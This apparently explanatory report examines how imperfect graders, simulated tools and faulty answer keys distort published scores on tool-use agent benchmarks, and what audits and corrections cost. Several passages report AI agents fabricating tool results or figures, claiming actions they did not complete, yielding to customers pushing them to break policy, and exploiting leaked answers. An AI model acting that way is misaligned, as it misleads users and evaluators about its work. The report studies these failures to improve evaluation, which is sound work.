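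This test slightly favors the validator, because it checks the arguments that the experiment altered and could fail an agent for the injected argument even if the final reply was right. This can explain only a little of the effect. In 157 pairs, a wrong parameter turned the run from a pass into a failure, and in 135 of those the reply also contained wrong values. Without the other 22, the effect would still be about 20 points.

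The effect was larger when the altered call ran without an error. In those pairs, the agents had solved 277 tasks with the original argument, and they failed 186 of them (67%) with the wrong one. It was rare for them to notice that the observation was about the wrong city and repeat the call.

Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed almost unaffected, with a change of only 0.6 points. It ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually no tool call to corrupt. An earlier version of the study interpreted the lack of tool runs as the model rejecting 95% of the wrong arguments. If a robustness test doesn't check whether tools ran, a model that doesn't use them will appear robust.

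### A pilot with real tools, and several withdrawn claims

All these results come from runs with simulated tools. To see whether simulation encourages fabrication, Gurram had four OpenAI models attempt 80 other tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. The models fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

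The study's preset threshold for equivalence was a difference of less than 10 points, and the pooled result met it. But 10 points is a generous margin when the rate is only about 14%. GPT-4.1 on its own didn't meet the threshold, because its rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools and the uncertainty was large. In most of the pairs that differed, the model had made a different choice about calling a tool before any tool ran, so the type of tool can't have been the cause. The pilot compared fabrication rates, not success rates, so it doesn't show that simulated and real tools give the same score.

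The study has other limits. Newer models have replaced all seven models in the main comparison, and every run used one harness whose flaws strongly affected the results. The validator relies on patterns Gurram developed while looking at some of the same data. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to other benchmarks, but the mechanisms could.

Later versions of the paper also withdrew several claims, including that a wrong argument leads to a wrong answer with a probability of about 0.62, and that rejecting bad arguments and recovering from them are unrelated abilities. Both of these claims relied on a scoring method that didn't measure what it was supposed to.

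A third concerned a monitor that withholds an agent's answer after tool errors, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. Under the substring rule, the monitor appeared to cut GPT-4o mini's wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8%. But it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same share at random would have cut the figure to 37.1%. When the validator regraded the runs, the monitor did worse than chance. It had withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the agent running without it had failed 100 of them. The same number of tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 failures.

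### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

A general formula shows how grading errors turn a true success rate into a published one. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of true successes that the grader passes, and f the share of true failures that it passes. The observed rate q is then

q = ps + (1 − p)f

The first term counts correct passes and the second counts false passes. Suppose an agent really solves 40% of its tasks, and the grader passes 95% of true successes and 20% of failures. Then

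q = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50

so the benchmark reports 50%.

A grader that overstates one agent's success rate can understate another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error changes direction at a true success rate of f/(f + 1 − s), where s is the share of real successes the grader passes and f is the share of real failures it passes. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, this rate is 80%. An agent below 80% gets too high a score because the grader wrongly passes more runs than it wrongly rejects, while the reverse happens to an agent above 80%.

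For an agent that never does a task, p is 0 and the published rate equals f. The do-nothing agent's 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks is an example.

An s of 0.95 may be optimistic. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, write grading programs for agent tasks. These graders rejected most invalid solutions, but they accepted just 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. On average, they accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on tasks that required checking tool calls and 27.7% on tasks that required checking the environment's state. Graders that people have tested carefully should do better. But if s were 0.70 and f were 0.10, an agent with a true rate of 80% would score 58%.

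An f of 0.20 isn't extreme either. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) used results from stronger tests to recheck passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes. That figure can't be compared directly with f, which is a fraction of failures rather than passes. If an agent scored 78% and 17.7% of its passes were false, its true rate would be about 64% and f would be about 0.39, assuming the original tests had rejected no good solutions.

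### How a weaker model can come out ahead

If s and f are the same for every model and s is larger than f, the models keep their true ranking, apart from chance. Under the formula, every gap between them shrinks to s − f times its true size. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, a true lead of 10 points becomes a published lead of 7.5.

The order can reverse when f differs between models. Suppose that s is 0.95 for both of these:

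| | True rate (p) | Failures passed (f) | Calculation | Published rate (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.05 | 0.57 + 0.02 | 59% |
| Model B | 50% | 0.30 | 0.475 + 0.15 | 62.5% |

Model A's actual success rate is 10 points higher than Model B's, but its measured rate is 3.5 points lower. B's measured rate exceeds A's once the grader passes more than 23% of B's failures.

Such a difference can easily arise, because f depends on how a model fails as well as on the grader. When a tool breaks, Model A might tell the user that it couldn't get the data, while Model B makes up a plausible figure. A judge that reads only the reply will fail A and may pass B.

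The judge panel in Gurram's study reversed the ranking of two models. It scored Gemini 2.0 Flash at 29.4% and GPT-4.1 nano at 20.6%, although the validator put Gemini 51 points behind. If the validator is roughly right, a single pair of values for s and f can produce this reversal only if the panel passed failures more readily than successes. Otherwise, the panel must have been much more lenient with Gemini's runs than with GPT-4.1 nano's.

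The programming tests also inflated some agents' scores more than others'. Among the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing solutions. Correcting the verdicts reduced the number of agents statistically tied for first place from 23 to five. It also reversed the order of the agents in eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores.

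Those eight reversals are weaker evidence than they seem, because removing the same share of passes at random caused about as many. As Dong, Zhan and Hu point out, neighbouring agents scored so close together that almost any change would have reordered them. The smaller leading group is better evidence that the false passes had distorted the leaderboard.

A grader can also become less reliable as the models it grades improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of graders used to train models. One grader that worked without reference answers caught 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% as the model producing them got stronger, so f in the formula rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Stronger models presumably make mistakes that are harder to spot. A grader like this would pass a larger share of the stronger model's failures, so loose grading doesn't always favor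 the weaker model.

The same review describes a grader that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. A model that solves more of the hard problems would therefore have more of its correct responses rejected.

### Can a formula undo the errors?

If s and f are known, solving the equation for p gives the true rate:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

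In the earlier example, (0.50 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) recovers the true success rate of 40%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, because medical screening tests also miss some cases and raise false alarms. The grader must be more likely to pass a successful run than a failed one, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states.

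Lee and colleagues apply the method to LLM judges. People grade a sample of the runs, the tester uses their verdicts to estimate s and f, and the formula corrects the score for the full set. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two replies, the correction reduced the error in the estimated win rates of all six models tested.

Researchers already use this correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which evaluates AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review items were similar. It estimated the model's error rates from 164 pairs and used them to correct the results for a set of 65,704. The formula gives a negative result when the observed rate is below f, so the study set those results to zero.

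Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's success rate without estimating s and f. It takes the judge's success rate on all runs and subtracts the judge's average error on the runs that people have graded. For example, if a judge passes 50% of all runs, and passes 52% of the graded runs while people pass 43% of them, the corrected rate is 41%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula's when the graded runs are a random sample. But Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the graded runs have a different true success rate from the rest, whereas the formula still works as long as s and f are the same in both.

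Both methods need human verdicts, so a tester could skip the judge and use those verdicts directly. On Chatbot Arena, using the human verdicts alone would have given a more precise estimate than correcting any of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected judge gave the more precise estimate.

#### When f is poorly known

The formula divides by s − f, so a poor grader magnifies any mistake in the estimates. Suppose the observed rate is 50% and s is 0.95, but the tester knows only that f is between 0.10 and 0.30. The corrected rate could then be from 31% to 47%.

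Even narrowing f to that range takes work. If the true value is 0.20, a tester needs about 60 failed runs to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need about 600 runs to fail that many times. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed eleven minutes per task, and at that rate one person would take about 110 hours to read all 600 runs.

Estimating a grader's error rates without human verdicts is risky. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) estimates them from how often a grader accepts the same plan when asked repeatedly. For eight configurations of Qwen models, the estimates of the false-acceptance rate were 16 to 31 points too low. For Llama-3-8B, the method got that rate about right but badly underestimated how often the grader rejected good plans.

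A score can't be corrected if the check passes every conversation, good or bad, because s and f are then both 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an automatic quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although people confirmed 23 separate defects in them. It could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule.

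#### When f differs between models

Human verdicts are expensive, so it is natural to estimate s and f once and reuse them for every model. The example of Models A and B shows why this can go wrong:

| | True rate | Published rate | Corrected with A's f (0.05) | Corrected with the average f (0.175) | Corrected with each model's own f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 59% | 60% | 53.5% | 60% |
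| Model B | 50% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 58.1% | 50% |

Using A's error rate for both models increases B's false lead from 3.5 points to 3.9, and using the average error rate increases it to about 4.5. Only estimating the error rate separately for each model restores the right order. A shared correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number, so it widens the gap that the faulty grader produced but can't reverse the ranking.

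Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead, but it appeared 12.7 points behind when Mistral Large was the judge. A correction shared by both models widened that apparent deficit to 33.0 points. With a different judge, the shared correction put Gemma 21.8 points behind.

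The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, s − f was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting range ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead.

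On the maths questions, the shared correction widened a false gap between the two models from 4.6 points to 8.9 with Mistral Large, although the true gap was only 0.3 points. This happened even though the judges' error rates for the two models weren't clearly different. These were exam questions, not tool-use tasks, but the formula is the same. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model, with its uncertainty, and making a weaker claim when the values are low or differ.

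## What makes a tool-use score more trustworthy, and at what cost?

Correcting a published score requires knowing the grader's error rates for each model, which few benchmarks have measured. Developers can do more good by repairing the tools, answer keys and grader before publishing any scores.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist shows where to look for flaws in a benchmark. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten benchmarks, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. None met every reporting criterion, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

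In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) applied the checklist to their own benchmark, in which agents use 809 tools from simulated versions of 35 services such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe. It met 28 of the 33 applicable items, the most of the six benchmarks they assessed. But they were grading their own work, and the total counts a missing disclosure the same as a grader that passes empty replies. It also doesn't measure how many of the benchmark's verdicts are wrong.

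### Did the tool change anything?

The most direct way to check a tool that changes data is to copy the stored data before and after each call and compare the copies. In one run in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent working for a user named Alice tried to resolve a ticket but named a different account as the resolver. The tool rejected the call, and the data did not change. The agent then named Alice, and the tool resolved the ticket. A grader that treated every requested action as completed would have recorded a violation that never happened.

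The same comparison would immediately expose MedAgentBench's fault, because the harness returns a success message without changing the data. The contract checker described earlier also compares snapshots, but it makes its own calls. A check during the run covers the calls agents actually make.

Comparing snapshots can't catch a faulty lookup, because a lookup changes nothing. Detecting that a simulated tool gives the wrong booking date requires comparing its reply with the real service's. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) did this in *Agent-Diff*, using automated tests to compare their copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar with the live services. They aim for equivalent behaviour only on the requests their tasks need. That limit is sensible, but an agent that tries something unusual may make a request outside it.

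Yang and colleagues ran about 33,000 unit tests on MultiVerse's services, which covered 88% of the executable code. The developers built the services from documentation, so a rule missing from the documentation could be missing from both the code and the tests.

Some simplifications will remain, and developers should disclose them in the tool's description, where the agent can read them. MultiVerse's appendix explains which functions its services leave out. This helps people who read the scores, but the agent doesn't have the appendix during a task.

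### Replaying the reference answer

Every MultiVerse task has a reference solution, a sequence of tool calls and replies that completes it. Yang and colleagues replay this solution automatically and require it to pass every check that applies to the task. A replay fails if the solution needs a tool that doesn't work, or if the grader rejects the benchmark's own answer.

Replay shows that the task can be done and that the answer key and the grader are consistent, but not that the key is right. τ-bench computes the expected database by running the reference actions, so replaying those actions would always produce a match, even when they break the airline's policy. The $1,628 in Task 7 could also pass a replay, because the reference reply would contain that figure if the task's author believed it.

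Results from many agents help show whether tasks are solvable. In MultiVerse's experiments, 12 models attempted each task three times in each of five harnesses, and at least one attempt passed on 394 of the 396 tasks. That is good evidence that most tasks are solvable, although a single pass in 180 attempts could be a false pass. Tasks that strong agents never pass are worth reading first, because they may be broken rather than hard.

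Replay also can't show whether the answer key leaves out other good solutions. To find these, Yang and colleagues checked the final data both with code that tests fixed conditions and with an LLM judge that compares the agent's changes with those of the reference solution and allows valid alternatives. When the two disagreed, the team examined the code and corrected conditions that were too strict. From an LLM review of sampled disagreements, they estimated that the code had wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts before the corrections.

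### Agents that should fail

Running an agent that does nothing is the easiest way to test a grader, because it needs no model. Such an agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, which the benchmark's developers would have seen if they had run one before release.

Testing an agent that guesses shows how often a lucky answer passes. MultiVerse's results include something close to this test. In one group of 100 tasks, the agent needs information that only the user has, such as her preferred dinner time. The agent finished without consulting her in 29.5% of attempts, and 4.7% of those attempts passed, usually because the agent's default choice happened to match the answer key or a record in one of the services hinted at the answer. These 248 passes make up about 1.4% of the 18,000 attempts at such tasks, so guessing adds little to the scores.

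Simple agents like these reveal only the faults they trigger. For example, an agent that outputs nothing won't reveal that a judge accepts confident but false claims. To test for this, a developer could run an agent that answers every request with "Your flight has been booked" and never calls a tool.

### Comparing everything that changed

Pysklo and colleagues look for a middle ground between checking only the conditions a task mentions and requiring an identical database. They save every table before and after the run, list every record the agent added, deleted or modified, and compare that list with the changes the task calls for.

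One of their tasks asks the agent to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent should delete the copy in the wrong folder, read the other, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. The correct list of changes has one deleted file and one new tag. An agent that deletes both copies fails because it has made two deletions, even if it tagged one of the copies first. An agent that also deletes an unrelated file fails for the same reason.

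Each condition states the kind of change, the table, the number of records and the required values of certain fields. A condition can require an exact value or only that the field contain a certain string, so the agent may be free to word the rest of a message. Someone still has to decide which fields to check. If the condition for a calendar event omits the time zone, an event at the wrong hour could pass.

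τ-bench compares the whole database, so it catches changes to unrelated data, contrary to what Pysklo and colleagues say. Agent-Diff's advantage is that it can allow harmless differences.

Neither method detects a change that the agent later reversed. If an agent cancels the wrong booking and then restores it exactly, the final data looks as if nothing had happened. Saving a snapshot of the data after every call would catch this.

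### An empty field on a hotel booking

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* begins with a traveller who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up her booking and tells her it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty.

ThinkingBox-Bench, which Microsoft built with the data company Toloka, has 507 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. Each attempt starts with fresh copies of the records and tools. At the end, the harness uses a channel the agent can't use to collect the records the agent changed, then compares them with the expected ones. In the hotel task, the booking must contain the request, and the support ticket must be marked as solved with the right resolution.

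The order of the agent's calls doesn't matter unless the task requires or forbids a particular action, but the resulting records must match the expected ones exactly. In Microsoft's example, the grader computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the final database and checks that it equals the expected hash. The expected text is "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". An agent that wrote "quiet room, not near the elevators or ice machines" would apparently fail, although hotel staff would understand it. Microsoft doesn't report how often ThinkingBox's verdicts agree with human judgments, so the size of this problem is unknown.

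Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on every task. GPT-5.4, the best of them but no longer among the leading models, succeeded in 65.4% of runs. It passed 91.1% of the tasks at least once, but only 25.3% in all 20 runs. It failed 45 tasks every time, and those tasks would be a good place to look for faulty answer keys.

### What should a judge decide?

In the hotel task, Microsoft uses an LLM judge only to check whether the agent told the customer that the room preference is subject to availability. An agent can say this in many ways, and no database field records it.

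Tool-Veritas applies the same principle. It agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 verdicts (95.5%), and in the other 19 it failed a run that the experts had passed. That rate is higher than the 69% to 90% that Vaghasiya and colleagues measured on four other benchmarks, but these runs were easier to grade. The experts passed 365 of the 420, so a grader that passed every run would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time.

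Vaghasiya and colleagues also tested Tool-Veritas on tasks from their own benchmark, where they could choose outcomes that code can check. They acknowledge that the tasks and models differ from those in their audit and don't present the result as a controlled comparison. A stronger test would use the same method to regrade the stored runs of another benchmark, such as BFCL.

In MultiVerse, one judge compares the changes in the data, another assesses the agent's final message, and a third checks whether the agent followed special instructions, such as sending a text message after an email. Each verdict is the majority of three separate judgements by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an audit of 200 runs, reviewers agreed with 97.5% of the sampled verdicts on data, 92% of those on final messages and 100% of those on instructions.

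The judge did worst on the agent's message, which is also the part that code checks least well. Using judges only for what the data can't show therefore leaves them with the hardest questions. This design is still safer, because a judge's mistake about a reply's wording can't make a run with an empty booking field count as a success. MultiVerse gets similar protection by requiring a run to pass every applicable check.

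Requiring a run to pass every check causes more good runs to fail. If four independent checks each wrongly rejected 2% of good runs, about 8% of good runs would fail.

### Reading the logs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper behind Princeton HAL. They then used Docent, a tool that has language models look for specified behaviour in logs, which record what the agent received, wrote and did during a run.

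The most serious fault Kapoor and colleagues found was in an agent supplied with τ-bench. Its prompt included actual test tasks among the worked examples for the agent to imitate. They removed this agent from their analysis, but only after paying for the runs. A grader could not have detected the leak, because the answers were correct.

On three other benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These obstacles may have caused only some of those failures, since an agent can get past an obstacle and then fail for another reason.

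*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this kind of reading. The evaluator decides what the analysis should establish, confirms that the logs contain everything needed, checks the model's labels against human ones, and then compares how often a behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. If agents took a shortcut only in runs that failed anyway, the shortcut hasn't raised their scores.

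They tried the procedure on 13 agents' runs of τ-bench's airline tasks. They first looked for suspicious tasks, meaning those with success rates below 5% and those that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two LLM judges then read the logs and answer keys without seeing the benchmark's verdicts, and the team checked each flagged task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine keys that conflicted with the policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight errors in the database or grading.

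Without those tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents averaged only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. The evidence that those tasks were faulty comes from the manual review and from Cuadron and colleagues, who had independently found many of the same problems. The increase isn't itself evidence of faults, because removing tasks that agents almost never pass reliably would raise the average this much even if the tasks were sound.

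The logs also showed differences that did not appear in the scores. In thirteen of the remaining tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

#### Is log analysis worth the trouble?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-built benchmark needs it, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The history of τ-bench's airline policy supports this. The argument that an unexpected route to success should count because only results matter has some force when the route is legitimate, as with Claude's ticket upgrade. But a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, where it won't have leaked answers to copy.

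The strongest objection is that reading thousands of logs requires an LLM judge, which brings back the problem that reading the logs was meant to solve. Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding one specified behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the task. That seems right for questions like "did the agent ask for consent?" It is less convincing for "should this run have passed?", but the team checked those answers by hand.

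A log also preserves any false information it records, so MedAgentBench's log would include the false confirmations. Dong and colleagues recommend releasing tool inputs and outputs, timestamps and state changes along with the scores.

Even a complete record of the outcome doesn't show whether an agent that gave the right flight price looked it up or guessed. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) treats this as a separate audit of whether the information an agent acquired supported its result.

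### Automated audits of the tasks

Log analysis requires agent runs, but an automated audit can start before them, using a language model to read the task itself and look for contradictions.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which has a model compare a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment description. In one scientific task, the instruction told the agent to analyse a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read a different file sampled at 100 hertz. Several rounds of human review had missed this mismatch. The benchmark's developers confirmed it along with 11 other defects.

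Tu and colleagues also tested BenchGuard on 50 biology tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20 (83.3%). Running all five cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. They produced 383 findings, many of which matched nothing the experts had corrected. Some of those were real problems the experts had missed, so, as Tu and colleagues point out, the share of findings that matched doesn't measure precision.

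Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, did measure precision. Their auditor, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of all tasks, and in 20.6% of the 3,337 tasks that involved agents or tool use. People then reviewed samples of the findings:

| Findings reviewed | Number | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
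|---|---|---|---|
| Major faults, from the task files alone | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor faults, from the task files alone | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major faults in SWE-bench Verified, with agents' logs | 25 | 92% | 96% |

If the 73% held for tool-use tasks, about 15% of them would have a confirmed major fault instead of 20.6%. This adjustment is rough because the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks of various kinds and a task can have several findings.

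The last row suggests that logs make an audit more accurate, though it covers only one programming benchmark. The auditor also misses some problems. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 problems that could be compared with the auditor's findings, and the auditor identified 14 of them exactly, or 17 counting partial matches.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by nearly 10%. As with the airline tasks, scores could have risen simply because the auditor flags tasks that agents find hard. Wang and colleagues argue from a statistical test that agents' failures didn't cause the extra findings from logs. A developer should still have a person confirm each finding before deleting a task, especially when the benchmark will be used to test a model from the same family as the auditor.

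The evidence is thinnest for the benchmarks this report covers. Tu and colleagues leave interactive tool use to future work because its tasks depend on a conversation as well as files. *AgentSuite*, a platform presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, audits widely used agent benchmarks by looking for mismatches between the request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring rules. Its developers report that its judgments closely match those of expert reviewers.

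### Reporting a range when the evidence is missing

Sometimes the stored record can't settle whether a run succeeded. A normal grader still has to say pass or fail. Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, propose a third verdict, "unknown", for runs whose records neither support nor contradict the claimed result. The score then becomes a range:

lowest rate = supported successes / all runs

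highest rate = (supported successes + unknown runs) / all runs

Gao and Zhou regraded stored runs from five benchmarks without changing the agents or the tasks. They calculated a lower success rate, which counts every run with an unknown outcome as a failure, and a higher one, which counts those runs as successes.

| Benchmark | Published rate | Range the evidence supports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
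| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench, shop | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

AndroidWorld and τ³-bench's shop tasks have the two largest problems in the table. For AndroidWorld, nobody saved the phone's final state in half the cases, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 16% to 66%. For τ³-bench's shop tasks, the records show whether nearly every run succeeded, and the published rate is six percentage points higher than they support. Gao and Zhou found that the grader could accept runs in which a required action had failed or the data was inconsistent. This edition already included more than 75 task fixes, so one round of corrections evidently doesn't remove every error.

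*AgentEval* tested what happens when a grader lacks the third verdict, "unknown". It took the records of 192 shop runs, 187 of which had achieved the goal under test, and hid fields that the grader needed. An ordinary checker marked all 192 as failures, while a version that first checked whether the record was complete marked them all as unknown. When half of the records were hidden instead, the range of possible success rates ran from 47.9% to 97.9%, which includes the true rate of 97.4% but is too wide to give a useful estimate of it.

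Two agents with overlapping ranges can't be ranked on this evidence. That is inconvenient for a leaderboard, but it gives developers a reason to save the data that is now missing. The ranges account only for missing evidence, not for luck in which runs succeeded, mistakes in the verdicts that the records did settle, or tasks with no clear right answer.

### What the repairs cost

Expert reading is the most labor-intensive remedy. The July 2026 audit took 89 hours for 496 runs, or about 10.8 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, as the description suggests, each spent less than four minutes per run on average, which isn't long for a complicated record. At 10.8 minutes each, the 71,280 runs in MultiVerse's experiments would take nearly 13,000 hours, so people can check only a sample.

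Building the tasks carefully is expensive as well. MultiVerse needed about 300 annotators, and a second company supplied some 60 people to check their work. Most university groups can't afford that, but they can run an agent that does nothing, replay their reference answers and spend $15 on an automated audit. These checks would have caught several of the faults described in this report.

Stricter checks can also reject valid work, as the false fails in Tool-Veritas show, and each condition added to block false passes increases that risk. A developer who tightens a grader should therefore test it on valid runs that look unusual, as well as on bad ones.

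Correcting a benchmark also means that new scores can't be compared with old ones, as the editions of τ-bench show. If only the answer key or the grader has changed, developers can regrade the stored runs and publish both results. If the tools or instructions have changed, they have to run the agents again, and some older models may no longer be available.

### What to ask of a published score

- Which edition of the benchmark, which harness and which judge produced it, and how many times did each agent attempt each task?
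- Do the tools carry out the changes they confirm, and did anyone compare their replies with those of the real service?
- What score does an agent get for doing nothing?
- Does the grader inspect the stored data, including data the task didn't mention, or only the agent's reply?
- How often did people who read the full record disagree with the grader, in which direction, and for which models?
- Did the developers publish the logs and final data, and how many runs can't be settled from them?
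- Is the gap between two models larger than the errors these questions reveal?
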